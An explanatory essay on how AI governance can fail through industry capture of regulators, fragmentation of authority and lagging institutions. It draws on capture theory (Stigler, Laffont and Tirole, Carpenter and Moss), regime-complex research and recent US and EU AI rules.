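# How AI governance efforts can fail: capture, fragmentation and lagging institutions

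## What AI governance is and when it can be said to fail

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and international arrangements meant to steer how artificial intelligence is made and used. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and the harms that most worry governments, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would fall largely on people who never bought the product.

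Efforts to govern a technology can fail for many reasons, including bad judgement. Three kinds of failure have long histories in other industries. The regulated industry can come to steer the rules (capture). Authority can be split among so many bodies that together they control little (fragmentation). Or the rules can arrive after the technology has changed (lag).

### The layers of AI governance

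The companies' own rules are the form of governance closest to the technology. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. This is self-regulation, because the company writes the policy, applies it and can rewrite it. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes in public, often to a government, but the company still faces no legal penalty for breaking it. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is a voluntary commitment. President Trump called it "morally binding", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

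Technical standards turn general duties into procedures an organisation can follow. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard written to support the EU's AI Act. It covers the quality-management system of a company that provides AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

AI governance also includes laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose "foundation" model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Anyone who trains one must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Developers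 with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, which used to be voluntary, though the company still decides most of what the framework contains. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same themes (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). At the national level, security agencies assess the cyber capabilities of new models under Executive Order 14409, but developers take part voluntarily.

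Several governments also run testing institutes. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until its recent renaming as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. By then all five major American developers had agreed to give it early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the agreements were voluntary, and the center had no permanent legal standing.

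International bodies form the outermost layer of AI governance. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, for example, is soft law, meaning guidance that states endorse without binding themselves.

### Capture, fragmentation and lag

Most careful writers now start from the definition of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). Under this definition, regulation is captured when an industry, by its own "intent and action", causes the law or its application to be consistently or repeatedly bent to serve the industry at the public's expense. The older literature dealt mainly with established firms obtaining rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened, removed or left unenforced. An AI company could in principle attempt either, by pressing for a licence too expensive for any newcomer or for a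 testing duty that requires nothing substantial.

Fragmentation is the division of authority over one problem among many bodies with no settled order among them. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the international layer as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with no central body and no hierarchy. They contrast it with trade, where the World Trade Organization is central. Federal countries have the same difficulty at home, and one remedy is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A bill that preempts state law can either tighten or loosen the rules, because a federal "floor" overrides only weaker state laws while a "ceiling" also overrides stronger ones.

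Institutional lag is the time between a change in the technology and the point when a suitable rule is in force and being enforced. Some lag is unavoidable, and some may be wise. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that a government that acts early may entrench a policy that does not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this account, SB 53 is an attempt to gather better evidence for later laws. Companies manage the risks and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims.

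### One rule from first idea to revision

A legislature might want developers to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release and to undergo a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines the company's safety practices. California has no such rule. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that the state's law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release and does not require developers to undergo audits. The nearest federal counterpart to such a rule is Executive Order 14409. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that agencies set a classified threshold for cyber capability under the order, and developers whose models cross it may let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected "trusted partners".

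The imagined rule starts with agenda-setting, when somebody has to persuade lawmakers that untested models are a problem worth their time. An industry can defeat the rule at this stage, without changing its text, by convincing lawmakers that company policies already deal with the problem. Divided authority can also do damage at this stage. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, some incoming committee leaders reportedly lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

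Drafting a rule settles whom it covers and who checks compliance. If a draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a company whose models are just over that threshold has a reason to ask for a higher one. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described industry efforts of this kind during the making of the EU's AI Act. But a fixed threshold can also become outdated without any lobbying, because dangerous models will fall below it if developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power. A threshold that misses models it should catch could therefore result from capture or from lag, and a reader can't tell which from the wording of the law.

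Next, somebody has to define an adequate test. Legislators seldom can, so they delegate the task to a standards body or an agency. In the EU, standards bodies draft the standard, and the European Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard has what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls a "presumption of conformity", meaning it counts as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. This gives the drafters a good deal of power, and much of the relevant expertise is inside the regulated companies. Problems can remain even when the companies are left out. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that outsiders cannot catch errors. The White House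 finalised the wider federal testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it to the public on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Enforcement takes staff, money and some distance from both the companies and the politicians. CAISI shows how limited these can be. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the center has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and that its officials were asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that the center will tone down its findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it prominence and funding. In CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official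 attributed the move of three of its senior staff to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Enforcement also depends on the size of penalties. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework and far less for the largest.

Finally, the legislature has to revise the rule as models change. A new California law normally takes effect the following January, and Moses notes that anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. One draft revision of the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, would preempt only state laws less strict than itself. It would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that the bill's Republican co-author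 had not agreed to the changes.

At several of these points, one failure can cause another. Late standards give companies an argument for postponing the duties that depend on them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because standards were late. A regulator that has fallen behind the technology has to ask companies what their models can do. This can lead to information capture, the influence an industry gains because regulators depend on it for facts or are overwhelmed by the amount of information it submits.

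Fragmentation helps a company that wants a lenient regulator, because the company can choose the jurisdiction or body whose rules suit it best, a practice known as forum shopping. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that picked their legal form to get the least rigorous supervisor. They also describe federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, preempted state mortgage laws for the institutions they oversaw. This second case suggests that preemption is not a simple cure for fragmentation, because a single national rule ends the confusion but also leaves the industry with only one regulator to win over.

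### What it takes to show failure

People who dislike a rule, or the lack of one, often say that industry has captured the regulator. Sometimes they are right. Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists reach this verdict far too easily, and they ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Provide a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the rule should achieve that is definite enough for others to show it wrong.
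2. Show that policy moved away from that public interest and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted, and intended, to bring the move about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The third requirement matters most, because a company's gain from a rule is weak evidence of capture when almost any rule benefits someone. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they complied with it, and inferred that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many veto points in American politics or public support would explain the standard's survival equally well.

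A motive is not enough to show capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission regulating the railroads would come round to their view. The letter establishes only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that they did.

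This is a demanding test, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss real cases. They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct airline regulator, as the closest American case to a full demonstration, but even there they find the proof of industry action incomplete. Wei and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The difference matters most for what scholars call cultural capture, where officials absorb the industry's assumptions through long contact. Wei and colleagues can count this even where companies merely take advantage of existing social ties, while Carpenter and Moss count it only if the firms deliberately set out to produce the result.

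The test is hard to apply to AI, even at its first step. When Wei and colleagues asked in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve, they found 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness, privacy and community empowerment, and a rule that serves one of these may well hurt another. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests judging regulation by the purposes that legislators have written into statutes. This works tolerably well for an agency that neglects its mandate, but it can't be used to detect capture of the statute itself, and there are few statutes on frontier AI.

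California's SB 1047 shows how hard the test for corrosive capture is to meet. The bill, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have required annual third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the narrower SB 53 has no such requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. To show that this was corrosive capture, an accuser would first have to argue that compulsory audits were worth their cost in 2024, when few bodies may have been fit to carry them out. The accuser would then need evidence that industry pressure changed the governor's mind, since he could have had doubts of his own. Later events also complicate the charge, because California has since created a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, and in September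 2026 Newsom ordered recommendations on making independent verification mandatory. The public record makes capture plausible but does not prove it.

The right response to capture depends on how strong it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the industry has reduced a rule's benefits but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or wholly replaced. They expect most cases to be weak, which calls for repairing the rule. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had.

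Fragmentation and lag can happen without anyone intending them, so a critic doesn't have to prove intent, but does have to show that something went wrong. Having many agencies is not a failure if each does its part. To show that fragmentation is a failure, the critic has to identify a duty that nobody performs, two rules that a company cannot obey together, or a gap that a company has used. For lag, the critic has to give dates that establish the delay and a reason to think that an earlier rule would have been better.

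No single kind of evidence can establish all of this. Interviews and internal documents reveal how companies try to influence officials, which matters because most such contact is private, but an interviewee who believes lobbying worked may be wrong. Records of spending and legislation show exactly who spent what and which bills died, but not whether the spending killed them. Outsiders can score companies against their own promises, but only as far as the companies publish what they do. Timetables measure delay and maps of institutions measure overlap, but neither measures any harm that results. Historical cases are the only source in which the outcome is already known, but there are few of them, and the industries involved differed from AI in ways that may matter.

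## Theory of capture: how an industry comes to steer its regulator

Capture theory began as an explanation of why democracies often fail to prevent rules that enrich an industry at everyone else's expense, even though the public far outnumbers the industry's members. Its founders looked at what each side stands to gain from a political fight. Later writers studied the regulators themselves, asking what officials know and whose opinion they value.

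### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

Suppose a rule change would be worth $1 billion to an industry of five firms and would cost each of 100 million people $20. The public would lose $2 billion, leaving society $1 billion worse off. But each firm has $200 million at stake, so one that spends $10 million on lobbying can expect to profit if the money raises the chance of the change by more than five percentage points. Hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $20, especially when one person's effort will almost certainly not affect the outcome.

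The economist Mancur Olson set out the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favourable policy benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Small groups suffer less from this "free rider" problem because one member's share can be large enough to justify paying alone. In the example, a single firm could fund the whole $10 million campaign and still profit. If 5,000 firms shared the same $1 billion, each would gain only $200,000, and somebody would have to collect contributions from at least 50 firms.

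In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulators in *The theory of economic regulation*. He claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

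Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products or fixed prices. He thought most industries would rather have barriers than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. By his figures, the American quota on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery.

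Voters can't easily punish politicians who grant such favours, because elections are infrequent and each vote covers every issue at once. A representative who refuses privileges to ten industries makes determined opponents of all ten and gains few supporters, since most voters never learn what the privileges cost them.

Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks, which by the early 1930s were taking freight from the railroads. Every state limited their weight, and he found that the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (so trucks competed less with the railroads) and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that the railroads' interests mattered, but also that the public's did, because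 heavy trucks do more damage to bad roads. He called the results of his second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, "not robust".

### A regulator who can hide what it knows

Stigler says little about how the regulator comes to serve the industry. Laffont and Tirole (1988) supply a mechanism in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. Their model has three players: a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that sets the payments to both.

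The firm's cost per unit is β − e, where β is low if its technology is efficient and high if it is inefficient, and e is the saving its managers achieve through effort. The managers' disutility from effort, ψ(e), rises more and more steeply as effort increases. The firm knows its technology, but Congress sees only the final cost, so it can't tell whether a low cost comes from efficient technology or from effort. The agency investigates and sometimes learns which technology the firm has. It can hide that evidence from Congress, but it can't fabricate evidence it didn't find.

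Congress must pay an inefficient firm enough to compensate its managers for their effort e, an amount written ψ(e). An efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one, reach the same final cost with less effort and keep the difference. If better technology lowers the firm's cost by Δβ, it needs only e − Δβ of effort, so it gains ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ) by hiding its efficiency.

Suppose, for example, that ψ(e) is e²/2, in millions of dollars, and that good technology saves $2 per unit. If Congress wants an inefficient firm to save $6 per unit through effort, it has to pay $18 million for that effort. An efficient firm posing as an inefficient one needs to save only $4 per unit through effort, which costs its managers $8 million, so it keeps the other $10 million. It would therefore pay up to $10 million to keep the agency quiet.

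Such payments are rarely cash. Laffont and Tirole mention later jobs in the industry, personal friendships and an absence of public criticism. These favours cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. If the firm has to spend $2 to give the officials something worth $1 to them, it can offer them at most $5 million worth of benefit for staying silent, and Congress can match that with a $5 million reward for reporting the truth. In general, the reward must be at least the firm's gain divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the extra cost of passing a dollar's worth of benefit to the agency.

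But rewards cost public money, so Congress also has a reason to shrink what the firm gains from secrecy. If it asks an inefficient firm to save only $4 per unit, that gain falls to $6 million and the necessary reward to $3 million. But an inefficient firm then makes less effort to control its costs. Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should accept some of this waste in order to pay a smaller reward. The efficient firm ends up with less than if it had no influence over the agency, so an interest group can be hurt by its own power.

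In the model, the agency can help an outside group only by withholding information from Congress, so a group has influence only if it gains when Congress is uninformed. Well-organised environmentalists can gain from this if pollution rises with output, because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output. They then want the same secrecy as the firm, and their pressure on the agency adds to the firm's. When the environmentalists want the firm to install cleaner equipment, keeping Congress uninformed hurts them, so they have no such influence.

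An AI testing agency has much the same structure. The developer knows its model, the agency may discover a dangerous capability, and the legislature depends on the agency's report. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad finding triggers a six-month ban on release that costs the developer $500 million, and that the developer must spend $4 to give officials $1 of benefit. It could then make silence worth $125 million to them, far more than any public salary. If a bad finding led only to a month of restricted release costing $40 million, silence would be worth at most $10 million. The lighter restriction protects the public less if the AI model is dangerous, a loss that corresponds to the wasted effort in the original theoretical model.

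An independent second tester may be a better way to lower the stakes. If it had a 90 percent chance of exposing the same capability, concealment would save the developer an expected $50 million even under the six-month ban, and the value of silence would fall to $12.5 million. Making it harder for the developer to reward officials, for instance by restricting their later employment, would lower that value further. This all assumes that the legislature wants to know the truth. Laffont and Tirole admit that a benevolent Congress is "clearly an oversimplification", and the assumption looks even weaker where legislators would welcome a quiet launch.

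### Influence that needs no payment

Officials may also serve an industry without receiving anything from it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how the volume of information that companies submit can have this effect. American law requires an agency that is writing a rule to consider everything that outsiders submit. Courts limit the length of briefs and exclude evidence that wastes time, but an agency has no comparable filter. A company can send in technical memoranda and comments, ask for meetings, petition for reconsideration and threaten to sue, and agency staff have to deal with all of it.

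The flood of material also drives away the opposition. A public interest group has to pay experts to read it all, and has trouble persuading donors that a dispute over technical details matters. Once the group gives up, both the record before the agency and the lawsuits against it come mainly from industry. This can happen even when officials are honest and, Wagner argues, even when no company is trying to manipulate the process. Some of her cases therefore fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent.

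Wagner argues that both secrecy and the volume of information shut people out. For AI, secrecy may be the larger problem at first, because developers hold most of the facts about their unreleased models. A law that forced them to disclose more could then replace the secrecy problem with a volume problem if the regulator lacked the staff to read the disclosures.

James Kwak, a law professor, studied a different route to capture in American bank regulation. In 1992 a California customer sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was under way, the federal agency that supervises national banks proposed a rule classifying late fees as interest, which meant that only South Dakota law applied, because Citibank had based its card business there. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won. In 2003 the same agency proposed to override more state law and received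 over 2,700 letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the proposal, so the volume of industry submissions can't explain why the agency kept the core of the plan.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, suggests that bank regulators had come to believe that what was good for the banks was good for the public. According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, officials are more inclined to accept a position from people of high status or people they regard as members of their own group. Social ties also influence officials, because ruling against people they know and will meet again is unpleasant. Kwak thinks these pressures operate alongside material self-interest.

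Cultural capture looks the same from outside as sincere agreement. Many economists who had no contact with bankers also favoured deregulation, and Kwak (2016) grants in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that there were plausible arguments for it at the time. Kwak also concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove, because a regulatory decision always has more causes than are needed to explain it and nobody collects data on officials' social lives. The same difficulty will arise with AI, where officials and developers may share a view of the technology because they trained together or because the view is right.

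### Two opposed theories of AI capture

People who accept all these mechanisms still disagree about what large AI developers want from capture. Some expect the developers to welcome strict rules as a barrier to competitors, while others expect corrosive capture, in which the developers seek weak rules or none.

The barrier theory owes much to Bruce Yandle's 1983 explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, of why laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays lasted so long. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers supported them because they sold more whiskey when the legal sellers were shut. Yandle had reviewed costly regulations as a government economist, and had been surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might succeed in getting rid of the regulations. He later called his theory "perhaps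 novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

In the AI version, people worried about catastrophe are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers. The large developers profit because the costs of compliance are fixed. If licensing and testing cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends a tenth of one percent of it, while a company with $40 million spends half. A duty to control a model after release could also rule out open models altogether, because anyone can download their trained parameters, and their developers cannot recall a model or monitor every user.

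Other industries offer some support. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators, and that many small banks closed after the costly Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the argument to AI, predicting that companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson therefore argues that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud and injury. The prediction is drawn largely from the theories of Stigler and Olson, so it is not yet evidence about AI companies.

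The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were mostly worried about the opposite outcome, that industry influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. On this view, developers want freedom to build and sell, and they worry more about audits and delayed launches than about small competitors.

Developers can use the language of safety to pursue this aim. A company may say that it takes the risks seriously, point to its own testing policy and conclude that a law is unnecessary or should require only what it already does. It may also direct attention to distant dangers that call for research rather than to present harms that call for liability. Here too the company borrows the Baptists' cause, but to get a weaker rule.

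A company's praise for "regulation" therefore fits both theories. They differ in what they predict about the details:

| What to look at | If developers want barriers | If developers want weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties with penalties | Large developers support them | Large developers support principles and oppose the duties |
| Amendments they request | No exemptions for small firms, costly licences | Higher thresholds, later dates, optional tests |
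| Small firms and open-model developers | They fight the large developers over the bill | They are mostly on the same side as the large developers |
| Federal preemption | A demanding national licence | A national ceiling with few duties |
| Years after enactment | Firm enforcement and fewer new competitors | Little enforcement and little change in conduct |

California's SB 53 fits the barrier theory poorly. It spares smaller developers the duty to publish a safety framework, so the heavier burden falls on the large firms that should benefit under the theory. This might not have surprised Stigler, who observed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. He noted that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest.

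Developers' aims might also change over time. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2022 collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, that an industry tries to shape a rule once it sees that some rule is inevitable. She suggests that this is why Facebook came to support regulation of privacy and content, and why carmakers endorsed tighter federal fuel standards in 2009, which spared them a patchwork of state rules. If she is right, a company's support for a rule is weak evidence of what it would have chosen freely when that support appears only as a stricter bill is close to passing.

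A rule that handicaps competitors can also be good for the public. In the same collection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines companies that already install a safety device and want the law to require it, so that competitors cannot undercut them by leaving it out. Their motive is commercial, but the requirement may still save lives. An AI developer that pays for careful testing could want every rival to test for the same reason.

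### The objection from strict rules

Sunstein mainly aims to reject Stigler's general claim, which he calls "false, even a kind of fairy tale". He lists counterexamples. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rearview cameras in new cars, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year, although the car companies strenuously opposed it. A year later the Environmental Protection Agency limited greenhouse gases from stationary sources over the protests of electricity providers. He argues that officials thought these rules would do more good than harm. Sunstein ran the White House regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012 and was one of the officials in several such cases, so he is hardly a neutral witness to their motives, but the industries' opposition is documented.

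In 1971 Stigler conceded that some rules are plainly onerous, but he called them exceptional and said that the same theory explained them. Presumably some other organised group had wanted them more. But if the theory can attribute lenient rules to the industry's influence and strict ones to better-organised opponents, no rule could count as evidence against it.

Peltzman offers a better reply, though it gives up part of Stigler's claim. He separates the creation of regulation from its operation. Industries often resist new regulation, and often lose. But the agency then has to run the programme for decades, and the industry is the group most likely to stay involved. He thinks capture theory explains this later stage well, but is poor at explaining why regulation begins or ends.

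Peltzman's own experience illustrates the weakness. In 1970 and 1971 he served on a federal committee that wanted more competition in rail and truck freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railroads and shippers, who stood to gain, barely lobbied. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee to drop the plan. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a priority, and it became law within five years. The truckers' stake had not shrunk, so a theory based on concentrated gains would not have predicted the timing. In Peltzman's account, inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the bankrupt railroads were costing Congress billions.

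A strict AI statute passed against the developers' wishes would be compatible with Peltzman's version of capture theory. The test would be how the agency later set thresholds and decided which violations to punish. If the agency stayed strict for years while developers were the only organised group pressing it, that would be evidence against his version too.

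## Theory of fragmentation and delay: many rule-makers and slow rules

Even a government that no company could capture might write weak AI rules, because strict rules may drive business to a country with looser ones. It might also write good rules too late.

### Two countries and a race to the bottom

Imagine that countries A and B each earn $100 billion a year from AI when both have strict rules. If only one of them loosens its rules, $30 billion of business moves there from the other. But each country with loose rules also causes accidents that cost both countries $20 billion, because the harm crosses borders. The yearly results, in billions of dollars, are:

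| | B has strict rules | B has loose rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A has strict rules** | A 100, B 100 | A 50, B 110 |
| **A has loose rules** | A 110, B 50 | A 60, B 60 |

If countries A and B both have strict rules, each earns $100 billion. A can raise its income to $110 billion by loosening its rules while B stays strict. If B's rules are loose, A earns $60 billion with loose rules and only $50 billion with strict ones. A therefore earns more with loose rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both loosen their rules and earn $60 billion each instead of $100 billion. Tallberg and colleagues see a risk of such a race to the bottom in AI, since countries with less regulation might gain an edge in applications such as autonomous weapons.

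A country gains $10 billion by loosening its rules, whatever the other country does, so a guaranteed penalty of more than $10 billion for loosening would end the race. No world government exists to impose one, but a trading partner might. Suppose a country with strict rules bans AI products from a country with loose rules, which costs the loose country $15 billion. A country that loosens alone then gets $95 billion, less than the $100 billion it would get by staying strict. But if both countries already have loose rules, neither bans the other's products, and the first to tighten its rules would drop from $60 billion to $50 billion.

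Each country's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. With these figures, A should stay strict only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections or shared test results could give A that assurance. In the original table, assurance would help only if B could also retaliate, because A would gain by loosening even if it were certain that B would stay strict. If B responded by loosening its rules a year later, A would gain $10 billion once and then lose $40 billion every year.

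The race does not always happen. If loose rules led to accidents that cost the country itself $35 billion, more than the business it could attract, it would keep strict rules out of self-interest. The race also stops if businesses have no reason to move. A company that wants to sell in a large market must follow that market's rules wherever it is based, and it may apply them everywhere if making two versions costs more than complying. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, after the home of the EU's institutions. The effect is weaker for dangers that arise in a developer's laboratory before anything is sold, or where a company can cheaply offer a restricted version in the strict market.

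### Overlapping institutions

Countries that want to escape the race have to reach an agreement somewhere, and they may have several institutions to choose from. The idea of a regime complex comes from Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of who owns seeds and plant genes. Raustiala and Victor found at least five sets of international rules on the subject, with no agreed ranking among them.

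In 1983 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, where developing countries dominated, adopted an undertaking that treated all plant genetic resources as the common heritage of mankind. The United States and, to a lesser extent, the European Union preferred to negotiate in trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange for stronger intellectual property rights. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect new plant varieties with patents or an effective alternative. Developing countries used a 1992 biodiversity convention to press for a share of the profits from genetic resources.

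The convention and the WTO had broadly the same member states, yet their rules partly conflicted. Environment ministries dominated the convention's negotiations and trade ministries dominated the WTO's, so a single government could be on both sides. Governments could contradict themselves on AI in the same way if their security, trade and technology ministries each negotiate in a different forum.

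Negotiators in a regime complex always start from existing rules. Raustiala and Victor found that when those rules conflicted, negotiators often adopted wording broad enough for everyone to accept and left the details to be settled in practice. Some states also wrote conflicting rules on purpose to force another body to reopen a question, which Raustiala and Victor call "strategic inconsistency". Such conflicts get resolved, but slowly. The Food and Agriculture Organization needed a new treaty to work through many of them, which came in 2002, 19 years after the original undertaking.

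States that dislike an institution can also pursue their aims elsewhere. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, argue that this becomes possible when a coalition cannot get what it wants inside an institution and has an alternative outside it. The institution will normally make concessions to keep the coalition, but it may not if it doubts the coalition's threat to leave or if some member can veto the change.

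The coalition may move to another existing body, as it did when it took the intellectual property dispute to the trade talks. American companies had first sought stronger patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote and developing countries resisted. The coalition may also found a rival body. Germany thought the International Energy Agency was too attached to fossil fuels, so with support from Denmark and Spain it led the creation of a separate renewable energy agency in 2009. By 2013 all but two of the older agency's members had signed up to the new one, and the older agency seems to have become more positive about renewables.

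A rival can therefore improve on an institution that has stopped responding. When the World Health Organization closed a struggling programme for children's vaccines in 1999, its critics set up an independent alliance the next year with help from the Gates Foundation. Morse and Keohane judge that the alliance has worked much better with industry and civil society than its predecessor. But a coalition needs money or market power to credibly threaten to set up a rival, so the freedom to choose among institutions mostly benefits those who are already strong.

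### One central body for AI

A single world body for AI might solve the problems that overlapping institutions cause. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) test that idea against the history of other international institutions. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and examine six considerations.

**Political power** is an argument for a central body. The WTO has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A central AI body with similar authority could keep other institutions' rules consistent with its own.

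Centralising AI governance can also make it more efficient and easier to take part in. When several bodies work on AI, each has to hire scarce technical experts, and poorer countries and public interest groups can't afford to attend every meeting. If they drop out while companies keep attending, fragmentation makes capture more likely.

**Slowness and brittleness** count against a central AI body. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, since the later talks also covered intellectual property and much else, but a central AI body would probably have a wide agenda too. Cihon and his co-authors add that negotiations over new technologies tend to stall when a few states hold most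 of the technology or when companies know far more than governments, and both are true of AI.

Once founded, a central body may be hard to change. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. As with federal preemption, lobbyists would have only one body to win over, but fragmentation doesn't guarantee protection from them, because powerful companies can afford to send people to many forums. A central body that failed conspicuously could discredit later and better proposals, and one that survived without achieving anything could block them. A network of institutions fails completely only if all its parts fail together. Expiry dates, scheduled renegotiation and a modular structure would make a central body less brittle, but its founders would have to include them from the start.

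Rule-makers also face a trade-off between **breadth and depth**, because strict rules keep countries out and rules that every country can accept tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for national pledges with few legal obligations, partly so that an American president could join without Senate approval. Several narrow AI treaties might bring in powerful states that would refuse a comprehensive one.

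**Forum shopping** can help or harm, depending on how the central body is designed. It lets states escape a deadlocked institution or choose a weak one. The United States has led most of the successful moves between forums. AI companies may also be able to choose between forums. Representatives of leading firms sat on the OECD's expert group on AI but seemed to give UN forums less priority.

**Policy coordination** also depends on design. A central body can prevent contradictory mandates, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate without one. A general tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral trade treaties came together in the WTO, but only after decades.

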